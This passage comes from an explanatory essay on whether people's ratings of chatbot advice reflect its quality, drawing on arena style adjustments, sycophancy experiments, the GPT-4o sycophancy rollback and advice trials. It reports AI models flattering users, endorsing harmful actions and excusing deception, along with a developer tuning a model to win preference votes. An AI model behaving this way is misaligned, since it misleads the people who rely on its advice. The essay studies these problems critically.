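The new part is g × z, where z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is how much extra length helps. To get z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum and rescales the result. A 20-word gap therefore has a large effect between answers of 20 and 40 words, and almost none between answers of 500 and 520. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

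The regression can separate the effect of length from the rest of a model's appeal because the same models are compared on many questions, and the difference in length between their answers varies. If model A tends to beat model B when its answer is much longer and lose when it isn't, the regression attributes A's wins to length. If A wins regardless of length, the regression attributes the wins to A's score.

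Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two replies were otherwise evenly matched, one that was longer by one unit on the rescaled measure (usually one standard deviation in regressions like this) would win 56% of the time. If Nora's raters responded to length in the same way, and the reassuring reply that won 70% of votes were one unit longer than its rival, adjusting for length would lower its win rate to about 65%.

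The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from a preference for longer answers.

These adjustments changed the rankings a good deal, as a few of the models show:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
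|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The leader stayed first throughout, so its lead did not depend on long or heavily formatted answers.

### Warmth

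In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the regression. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative ("strongly dismissive", angry or sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic and highly encouraging). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Emoji made almost no difference.

Those win rates overstate the effect of tone alone, because cheerful answers differ from neutral ones in other ways. Adding length and formatting to a regression that included only tone and emoji lowered the coefficient for a very positive tone from 0.042 to 0.029. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people asking chatbots to insult them for fun. Most of the site's questions are unlike Nora's, and a cheerful tone that suits a trivia question could annoy someone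 whose brother has just humiliated her.

Developers can exploit these tastes. Also in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. The site's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version was among those that fell in the rankings after the adjustment for style and tone. Companies can also choose what to enter. According to Arena's *FAQ*, they test unreleased versions on the site under codenames, and a version appears in the public ranking only if it meets both the company's criteria for release and the site's rules.

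### Style adjustment in 2026

Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to choose the answer that "best fits your needs". Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without the style adjustment. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Anyone adjusting votes on life advice would therefore need to estimate the effect of style from such votes.

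Arena has since used the same method to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began interrupting some ordinary chats to ask users to compare two models. These users tended to favor the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. In May it added a term for each bias to the regression.

Votes from the site now also train automatic judges. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes a service, launched in July 2026, that ranks models using preference models built from millions of users' choices. Unless someone corrects for style, a preference model trained on such votes will favor long answers too.

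### When style is part of the advice

Correcting for length can remove some of the effect of better advice, unlike correcting for a reply's position on the screen, since Nora doesn't get better advice because a reply appears on the left. Suppose one adviser tells her to go to the wedding and adds that she could phone her brother first and leave before dinner. Another tells her to go because family matters, then repeats that reason twice in different words. If the replies have the same length and formatting, the regression lowers both scores by the same amount, although only the first adviser used the extra words to help her.

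LMSYS acknowledges that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. A style-adjusted score estimates which model would win if both wrote answers of the same length and format. It helps show whether padding raised a model's rank, but it isn't a purer measure of quality. If good advisers write more because they have more to say, the adjustment will count part of their skill as style.

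Formatting raises the same difficulty because the regression would count a helpful numbered list the same as a misleading one. A list could help Nora see that she has choices besides attending everything and staying home, or it could make three vague suggestions look like a plan.

Warmth may matter even more in personal advice. Howe argues that people who don't feel heard are less likely to accept advice, so a sensible but cold reply may fail. If so, a rater who prefers the warmer reply may be correctly predicting which one Nora would act on. But warmth also makes bad advice easier to accept. The donation experiment is another reason for caution, because participants found the chatbots more convincing but did not donate any differently.

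Experiments can separate style from content more cleanly than regressions on existing votes, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. For factual questions, researchers can plant errors in well-written answers and see whether raters notice. Wu and Aji did this in *Style Over Substance*, asking paid raters, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Researchers can't plant errors in the same way in advice about whether to attend a wedding, because they have no correct answer to start from.

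Researchers could instead write each recommendation in each style. Nora's raters might see warm and blunt versions of a reply telling her to go, and warm and blunt versions of one telling her to stay home. Raters would be responding to tone if they preferred the warm replies whatever the recommendation, and to the recommendation if they preferred the replies telling her to go in either tone. To test whether a list distracts or helps readers, researchers could give some readers the list and others the same options in a paragraph, then ask both groups a day later what they could do.

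Even this design has limits, because changing the tone of some advice also changes its content. The columnist who mocked the marine biologist was partly telling her that she was being absurd, and a gentle version would have left that out.

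## Whether raters reward agreement and flattery

The reassuring reply to Nora takes her side, so it differs from the challenging one in content as well as tone. If raters favor replies that side with the asker, the reassuring reply will get extra votes, and adjusting for length, formatting or warmth can't remove them.

If Nora's brother humiliated her for no reason, a reply that takes her side is accurate, not sycophantic. But a rater who has read only her paragraph often can't tell whether the facts warrant agreeing with her.

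### How often chatbots side with the asker

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a newspaper columnist.
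- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, the readers found against the poster.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

GPT-4o sorted the replies in the first and third sets into those that explicitly endorsed the action, those that explicitly did not, and those that took no explicit position. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among replies that took an explicit position. For the forum posts, the models could only give a verdict for or against the poster.

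The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans" on average. The underlying numbers show that this is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. An earlier version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, lists the counts for the requests for advice. People endorsed the action in 39.1% of their explicit replies, and the models averaged 87.4%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of the forum posts and the action in 47% of the harmful statements, so the 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47. It can't be a relative increase over all three sets, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero.

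The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the replies. We can use the same counts to see what happened across all the replies to requests for advice:

| Type of reply | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorses the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly does not endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 69% | 72% |

People and models took an explicit position about equally often. The models endorsed actions twice as often as people did, but they differed more in how rarely they objected. Mistral-7B and Qwen endorsed actions only about as often as people did, yet endorsements made up a high share of their explicit positions because they hardly ever objected.

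The 51% on the forum posts does not by itself show that a model favors the asker, because a model that chose verdicts at random would also clear about half of the posters whom voters had condemned. We would also need the model's verdicts on posters whom the voters cleared. If it cleared 95% of those, it would be lenient, but if it cleared only 51%, it would be guessing.

The models also varied in how often they endorsed the harmful statements, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

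Models seldom told users outright that they were right, according to Stanford (2026). One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The reply called the behavior "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A rater could take this for a balanced assessment, although it excuses the lie.

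### What agreement does to people and their ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four family conflicts from the forum. In each case, voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. In one conflict, a man spending Christmas with his family at his brother's house tells their parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Without knowing the voters' verdict, participants read one reply that either approved of what they had done or said they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict.

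In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants in all three experiments answered on scales of about seven points. The table shows how much higher or lower they scored after an approving reply than after a disapproving one. The first two rows also give the percentage change in parentheses.

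| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (28%) | −1.04 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
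| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combined apologizing, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behavior. The messages to the other person showed a similar difference. Of the participants who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Approval made people less willing to make amends, and it raised ratings modestly. In the live chats, the approving chatbot scored about 9% higher on quality than the disapproving one, which politely told people they were wrong. This implies that the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the spread we estimate from the paper's confidence interval, a random participant from the approving group would rate quality higher than one from the disapproving group about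 59% of the time.

The first experiment also tested whether a friendly tone was responsible. Half of the replies were neutral and machine-like, while the other half had the same content in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there". Tone made no significant difference to whether participants felt in the right or wanted to make amends. Approval raised quality ratings even when the tone was neutral, and the 0.64 in the table comes from that comparison. A reply to Nora could therefore still win votes by agreeing with her, even without a warm tone.

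In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the same words as better and more trustworthy when they thought a person had written them, but approval influenced them about equally in both cases. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, which is a problem for people who consult a chatbot because they think it has no stake in the quarrel.

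The experiments compared two extremes, approving and disapproving advice, and had no group that got balanced advice or none. We therefore can't tell how much of each difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say participants often read neutral replies as approving, which makes a middle condition hard to design.

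Another problem with the live chats is that the chatbot's verdict did not depend on the facts. The researchers asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and nobody checked who was at fault. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the disapproving chatbot condemned them anyway. For participants who had done nothing wrong, being less willing to apologize may have been reasonable.

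### When a forum's verdict conflicts with a recipient's rating

In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the claim that approval was unwarranted is based on the forum voters' verdict. But those voters are laypeople, as are the participants who rated the approving replies higher. The voters judged that the man who announced the pregnancy was in the wrong, while participants asked to imagine being him gave a higher rating to the reply that said he wasn't. We can't settle which reply is better by asking laypeople if the answer depends on which laypeople we ask.

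One reason to give the voters' verdict more weight is that they had no feelings to protect. Another is that they heard only the poster's side. People usually describe their quarrels in their own favor, so a verdict against the poster is more convincing than one for the poster. If 90 of 100 strangers thought Nora was in the wrong after reading her own angry account, she would have good reason to reconsider.

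But a verdict on blame wouldn't settle whether Nora should go to the wedding. Her brother might ruin her day there even if the voters decided that she had provoked him, and she might be happier in ten years for having gone even if they decided that he was entirely at fault.

Having no stake in a conflict also protects raters from being swayed less than we might expect. Like the forum voters, participants in the first experiment were strangers to the conflicts, though they imagined themselves in them. Their average rating of whether they were in the right was about 3.3 out of 7 after a disapproving reply and 5.3 after an approving one, so a single reply was enough to move the average across the midpoint. The comments that forum voters see before voting may sway them in the same way.

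The human answers that Cheng and colleagues used as their standard for advice raise a similar difficulty. Almost all of them were the highest-rated Reddit comments, and forum voters sometimes reward harshness. One comment told a poster who had become involved with a younger colleague that they were selfish and deluded. Another 39 answers came from the newspaper columnists studied by Howe and colleagues. In that study, lay raters preferred ChatGPT's answers to the columnists' about three-quarters of the time.

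Cheng and colleagues use the human answers to measure how common endorsement is, and do not claim that these answers show how a model should behave. They acknowledge that Reddit reflects the norms of a particular community, but they got similar results with judgments from paid online workers, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one forum. But the paid workers were also outside raters, so the similar results don't show whether outside raters judge these conflicts better than the people in them.

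In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show a causal effect and calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. But Meng questions the standard of comparison. In passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert answers may not represent how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

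In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues say the right human comparison depends on the role we expect a chatbot to play. People use chatbots as advisers, neutral outsiders and assistants, sometimes all at once, so no single comparison is perfect. They chose third parties with no stake because people often treat chatbots as neutral. They leave open whether the asker's friends would have agreed with the chatbots more or less often than strangers did.

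Nora's best friend might well tell her to skip the wedding, but the friend probably knows Nora's brother, remembers the last three quarrels, and will hear about it for years if the advice goes wrong. A chatbot that agreed just as readily would have none of these reasons to be careful. It may still be a reasonable substitute for the friend for one evening if Nora wants support, but its agreement is misleading if she wants to know how the quarrel looks from outside.

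Researchers could test for sycophancy without relying on the forum or the recipient. They could write one account of the quarrel from Nora's side and another from her brother's, and give each to the same adviser in a separate conversation. If the adviser tells each sibling that the other was entirely to blame, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the test would expose unwarranted agreement even if nobody knew who was at fault.

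### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

In another experiment, Hall and Hart (2026) compared two reactions from the same recipients, so the result doesn't depend on what outsiders think of them. The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and Lee (2026) describes it in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post about why people choose agreeable AI. Each of 438 participants picked a romantic or relationship issue they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings.

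Participants who talked with the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more, and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign that they were thinking harder.

People liked the affirming chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one, so the two measures would rank the chatbots differently. Both rankings come from the recipients, and neither requires us to decide who was right about the relationship.

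The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and engagement. Cheng and colleagues had no ordinary chatbot group. The result suggests that, without special instructions, at least one widely used chatbot was more inclined to agree with users than to challenge them.

Still, people can feel they have learned something without having learned it. Longer messages are ambiguous too. If a chatbot tells Nora that her brother may have a point, she might write three paragraphs because she is reconsidering or because she is arguing back. The experiment covered one conversation about one kind of problem, and Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. But it does show that asking people only which chatbot they like would miss something they say they got from the one they liked less.

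### When validation is good advice

Some people who ask whether they are in the wrong are not. For a woman who apologizes after every quarrel with a controlling partner, the most useful reply may be that she did nothing wrong and should stop apologizing. If she accepts it, she will feel more in the right and be less willing to repair the relationship, so Cheng and colleagues' measures would not distinguish this good advice from harmful flattery.

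Other people aren't trying to make a decision. A man whose father has just died may ask whether he should have visited more often, though he can no longer visit. Lee points out that a chatbot could be accurate but cruel if it starts by contradicting someone who needs comfort on a hard day. Lee adds that a chatbot that always disagrees is as useless as one that always agrees, since users need to hear what they have overlooked.

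Praise may comfort people even when they don't believe it. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes ChatGPT users who knew it was an unreliable adviser but found its validation comforting during grief, stress or loneliness. One said she found it too sycophantic to trust but enjoyed its approval "even as I'm rolling my eyes". These are anecdotes, but they show how a high rating can accurately reflect that a user felt better while providing little evidence that the advice was sound. Such ratings would be more worrying if these users followed the advice when deciding whether to leave a job.

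An adviser can validate a feeling without endorsing an action, for example by telling Nora that anyone would be hurt by what her brother said, but that she should phone him before she decides. In the live chats, the researchers told both chatbots to be polite and to acknowledge the participant's feelings when appropriate, so the approving chatbot's higher ratings came mainly from its verdict on what participants had done. A chatbot could stop giving unwarranted approval without becoming cold, though it might still lose some votes.

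Cheng and colleagues also found that the approving chatbot invited the participant to consider how things looked to the other person in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disapproving one did this much more often. A reply to Nora could mention her brother's point of view without taking his side. That would give her more to think about even if she turned out to be right.

### How a taste for agreement gets into a chatbot

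Researchers had found a preference for agreement in ratings of language models well before these experiments. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, examined human votes and the preference models trained on them. According to Lee's summary, both people and preference models tended to choose answers that matched the user's stated views, and in a non-negligible share of cases they chose well-written sycophantic answers over correct ones. Lee also reports that training a model to score well with a preference model sometimes made it less accurate.

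Evidence from factual questions doesn't depend on anyone's moral judgment, because a sycophantic answer can be shown to be false. If raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy even when errors can be checked, there is little reason to expect them to resist agreement in advice about a wedding, where errors can't be checked. But agreement may also be deserved more often in that kind of advice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that earlier evidence on the link between training and sycophancy was mostly observational. They work out mathematically when training will amplify a habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs. In their idealized version of RLHF, training makes each reply more or less likely according to its score, by a factor of exp(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If every agreeing reply scores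 d higher than every other reply, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × d)

A moderate preference for agreement among raters can produce a chatbot that almost always agrees. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user in half of its replies, and agreeing replies win 70% of comparisons, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.85. After training, the chatbot will agree 70% of the time if β is 1, 84% if β is 2, and 93% if β is 3.

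The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. If it agreed in only 1% of its replies, a β of 2 raises this to about 5%. This kind of training makes replies the model already gives more common, so it has little effect on a model that almost never gives the sycophantic reply. Shapira and colleagues also tested preference models on existing questions. The models often gave higher scores to agreement with a false belief, and the gap in scores predicted whether optimization would make a model more sycophantic.

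In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it was sycophantic. The update included a signal from users' thumbs ratings, along with changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

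Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests and feedback from test users looked good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because of the favorable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

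OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had reviewed early use and feedback and concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. If Nora had asked it about the wedding that weekend, it might have encouraged her to send her brother a furious message.

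In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests looked good.

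The episode is good evidence that users can rate a model favorably even when its developer considers it unacceptably sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published no figures from the user test. It also doesn't show that users' judgment is worthless, since their feedback after the launch was one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update. The company also judged the update by its own published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. Someone who thinks good advice is whatever users prefer could argue that OpenAI should have kept the update if its ratings had stayed high.

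### How much agreement raters can reward before ratings backfire

Even if raters like agreement, choosing the advice they rate highest may still do more good than choosing at random. It depends on how much they like agreement and on whether agreeable advice tends to be worse. A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose that raters score each reply as

rating = benefit + w × agreeableness

where w is the weight that raters give to agreeableness. We measure benefit and agreeableness in standard deviations from the average reply, so that an average reply scores zero on both. We also assume a correlation of −0.5 between them, which means that more agreeable replies tend to be less beneficial.

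A reply with one more unit of benefit gains one rating point directly. But it will on average be half a unit less agreeable, which costs it 0.5w points. The covariance between benefit and rating is therefore

1 − 0.5w

When w is below 2, picking the top-rated reply gives more benefit on average than picking at random. When w is exactly 2, the gain and the loss cancel, so the two methods do equally well on average. When w is above 2, picking the top-rated reply does worse on average.

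The table shows what happens when we pick the top-rated of ten replies, assuming that benefit and agreeableness jointly follow a bell curve.

| Weight on agreeableness (w) | Average benefit of the top-rated reply | Average agreeableness of the top-rated reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.54 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | +1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | +1.33 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +1.45 |
| 4 | −0.43 | +1.49 |

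Raters who care equally about benefit and agreeableness (w = 1) still pick advice that is well above average, though they get only half the improvement that unbiased raters would. So evidence that raters reward agreement doesn't by itself show that following their votes is worse than ignoring them. A chatbot can also become more agreeable and more beneficial at the same time, as happens here whenever w is between 0.5 and 2.

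With 100 replies to choose from instead of ten, the average benefit of the top-rated reply rises to +1.25 when w is 1 and falls to −0.47 when w is 3. A developer who optimizes harder against the same ratings will therefore help users more when w is 1 and harm them more when w is 3.

Suppose, in the same model, that forum voters dislike agreeable replies as much as recipients like them, so that w is −1 for the voters and 1 for the recipients. The voters' favorite of ten replies would have an average benefit of +1.33, compared with +0.77 for the recipients' favorite. The voters would choose better advice only because we assumed that agreeable advice tends to be worse.

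That assumption won't hold for every kind of question. With a correlation of −0.25, picking the top-rated reply would do harm only if w exceeded 4, but with a correlation of −0.8, any w above 1.25 would be enough. For the grieving man, agreeable replies may tend to be better, and then no positive w would make the top-rated reply worse than average. A company that pooled ratings from grieving people and people deciding whether to quit their jobs could find that the same training helped the first group and harmed the second.

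The scores of real replies may also not follow a bell curve. Shapira and colleagues point out that even if sycophantic replies score lower on average, a few with extremely high scores can matter more as optimization gets stronger. Light training might then reduce sycophancy, while heavy training on the same votes increases it.

We can't determine w for advice like Nora's from the experiments described above. In the live chats, approval raised quality ratings by 0.46 points, but some participants were in the right, so part of that increase could be because the approving replies helped them more. To separate the effect of approval from that of benefit, researchers would need to measure how much each reply helped its recipient without using the recipient's rating of it.

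## Whether highly rated advice leaves people better off

To find out whether highly rated advice helps people, researchers need a rating made when the advice is given, a separate measure of how the recipient is doing later, and a comparison group that received different advice or none.

Suppose people in Nora's position rate a chatbot's advice, and a year later those who rated it highly are doing better than those who didn't. The advice may not be the reason, because people with mild quarrels may be easier to please, and mild quarrels tend to resolve on their own. Randomly assigning people to different advisers addresses this problem, since mild and bitter quarrels will then be about equally common in each group. If people rate a reassuring adviser above a challenging one, but both groups are doing equally well a year later, the higher rating didn't indicate a greater benefit.

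Few studies combine ratings, random assignment and later outcomes. Cheng and colleagues had ratings and randomly assigned groups, but they measured willingness to repair a relationship right after the conversation, so we don't know whether any relationships recovered. Chatbot companies have plenty of ratings but usually learn what happened only if the user comes back and mentions it. Following up with people is expensive, and if those whose decisions went badly are less likely to answer, the advice will look better than it was. Researchers also can't ethically assign people to receive advice that the researchers expect to do harm.

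The benefit of one conversation is probably small, and detecting small effects requires large samples. Researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. A difference of 0.3 requires about 175 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

### The UK AI Security Institute trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has come closest to a full test. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose to focus on health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

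In eight of the versions, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen subject. These versions covered every combination of three features: whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether the model had access to the participant's personal details and survey answers. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

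By then, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, whose chatbot had made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed them. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the rate for personal advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% of those who called their problem very severe said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

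Right after the conversation, participants rated the advice on qualities such as safety, concreteness and value to them. None of these three ratings predicted who followed the advice when the analysis also included how surprising it was and whether people intended to follow it. Intention was the strongest predictor, and people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. Valuing the advice may still have made people intend to follow it, but in this analysis that would be counted as part of intention's effect.

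Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. The table shows differences in how much that score had changed since before the conversation, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice, compared with hobby talk | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
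| Personalized advice, compared with hobby talk | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed personal advice, compared with did not | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed hobby advice, compared with did not | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

According to the paper's abstract, personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but this is relative to the control group, whose mood had just improved from talking about something they enjoy. Talking about a family quarrel for twenty minutes could easily leave Nora in a worse mood than talking about gardening for twenty minutes, even if the advice was excellent. The difference between the groups was gone after two to three weeks.

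The last two rows show why the comparison group matters. People who followed GPT-4o's personal advice were doing better weeks later, but people who followed suggestions about hobbies gained at least as much, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the personal advice worked. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good. Or, as the researchers caution, people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

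Asking people later whether the advice had helped didn't solve the problem. At the follow-up, participants answered "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" on a five-point scale. Those who had followed personal advice answered about one point higher than those who had not, and the gap was almost the same for hobby advice. A company that asked only its own users would have concluded that its personal advice was helping them.

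One result does suggest that recipients' judgments carry some information. People who followed personalized advice gave it slightly more credit for making them feel better than people who followed generic advice gave theirs. Well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 higher in the personalized groups. Participants were randomly assigned to the type of advice, so differences between the people can't easily explain this. But the gain was tiny, both measures were self-reported, and even the personalized groups did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

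### What a null result says about one piece of advice

Based on the trial, one conversation of this kind is unlikely to improve the average person's general well-being within three weeks noticeably more than a chat about hobbies would. The trial is much weaker evidence about whether any particular piece of advice was good.

A general score can understate a specific benefit. If Nora phones her brother and they make up, her answers about sleep, physical symptoms and work may barely change. An average can also hide benefits that only some people receive. If one in ten participants gained 0.4 points from the advice and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.04, which is within the interval for the follow-up. Gains and losses could also cancel out. The researchers looked for hidden harm and found that about 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short measures of depression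 or anxiety, whichever conversation they had. This is evidence against the advice having made a large group of people depressed or anxious, but it doesn't show whether the advice led people to make decisions they would come to regret.

A follow-up can also come too early. One sent two to three weeks after Nora asked for advice would reach her around the day of the wedding, before she could know how staying away had affected her brother.

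The trial could not test how people rate bad advice because participants saw very little of it. A second model screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced any that looked harmful. According to the researchers, only 22 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply without this filter. To build it, they had clinicians, career coaches and family counselors grade examples of advice from safe to severely harmful. Agreement among these professionals was only 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples before training the filter. Experts who disagree this much about which advice is harmful would also have trouble agreeing on which is best.

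### Financial advice, where there is a partial answer key

Choosing investments is a personal decision, but experts can at least check whether a choice fits the investor's stated aims. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check to compare people's ratings of a chatbot with the quality of their decisions. They recruited 64 people at a university and split them between two experiments. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious planner who wants regular dividends. A chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies' stocks. The participant ranked the stocks and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

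The answer key was a financial expert's ranking of the same stocks by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met. It didn't depend on which stocks later made money.

In one experiment, 31 participants with valid data tried two chatbots. The researchers instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be reserved and conscientious. The extroverted chatbot used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account and expressed more uncertainty.

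| Measure | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between participant's and expert's rankings (−1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 | – |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.18 |
| Usefulness of suggestions | 5.54 | 5.42 | 0.43 |
| Emotional trust | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.60 |

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot adviser, although their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking with it. Takayanagi and colleagues call this worrying. They write in their abstract that users also reported more satisfaction and emotional trust, but the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and the difference in trust was significant only among participants whose preferences both chatbots had recorded reasonably well.

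The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice is also weak. The paper reports no significance test for the gap of 0.14 between 0.12 and 0.26. Correlations between random rankings of four stocks have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the participants' scores varied about that much, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.15, and two equally good advisers would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

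The difference in quality was clearer in the other experiment, which had 29 valid participants. The average match was 0.11 with an adviser that had no information about the investor and 0.48 with one that had correctly recorded most of the investor's preferences. When the adviser had recorded them badly, the match fell to −0.23, so participants tended to favor unsuitable stocks.

Ratings were much less sensitive than this. Even when the personalized adviser had the preferences right, satisfaction was 5.81, compared with 5.43 for the adviser that knew nothing. The difference was not significant at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that participants couldn't reliably tell good advisers from bad ones. Still, in these successful cases, all seven average ratings were higher for the better adviser. The study had too few participants to show whether people missed the difference in quality or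 noticed it slightly.

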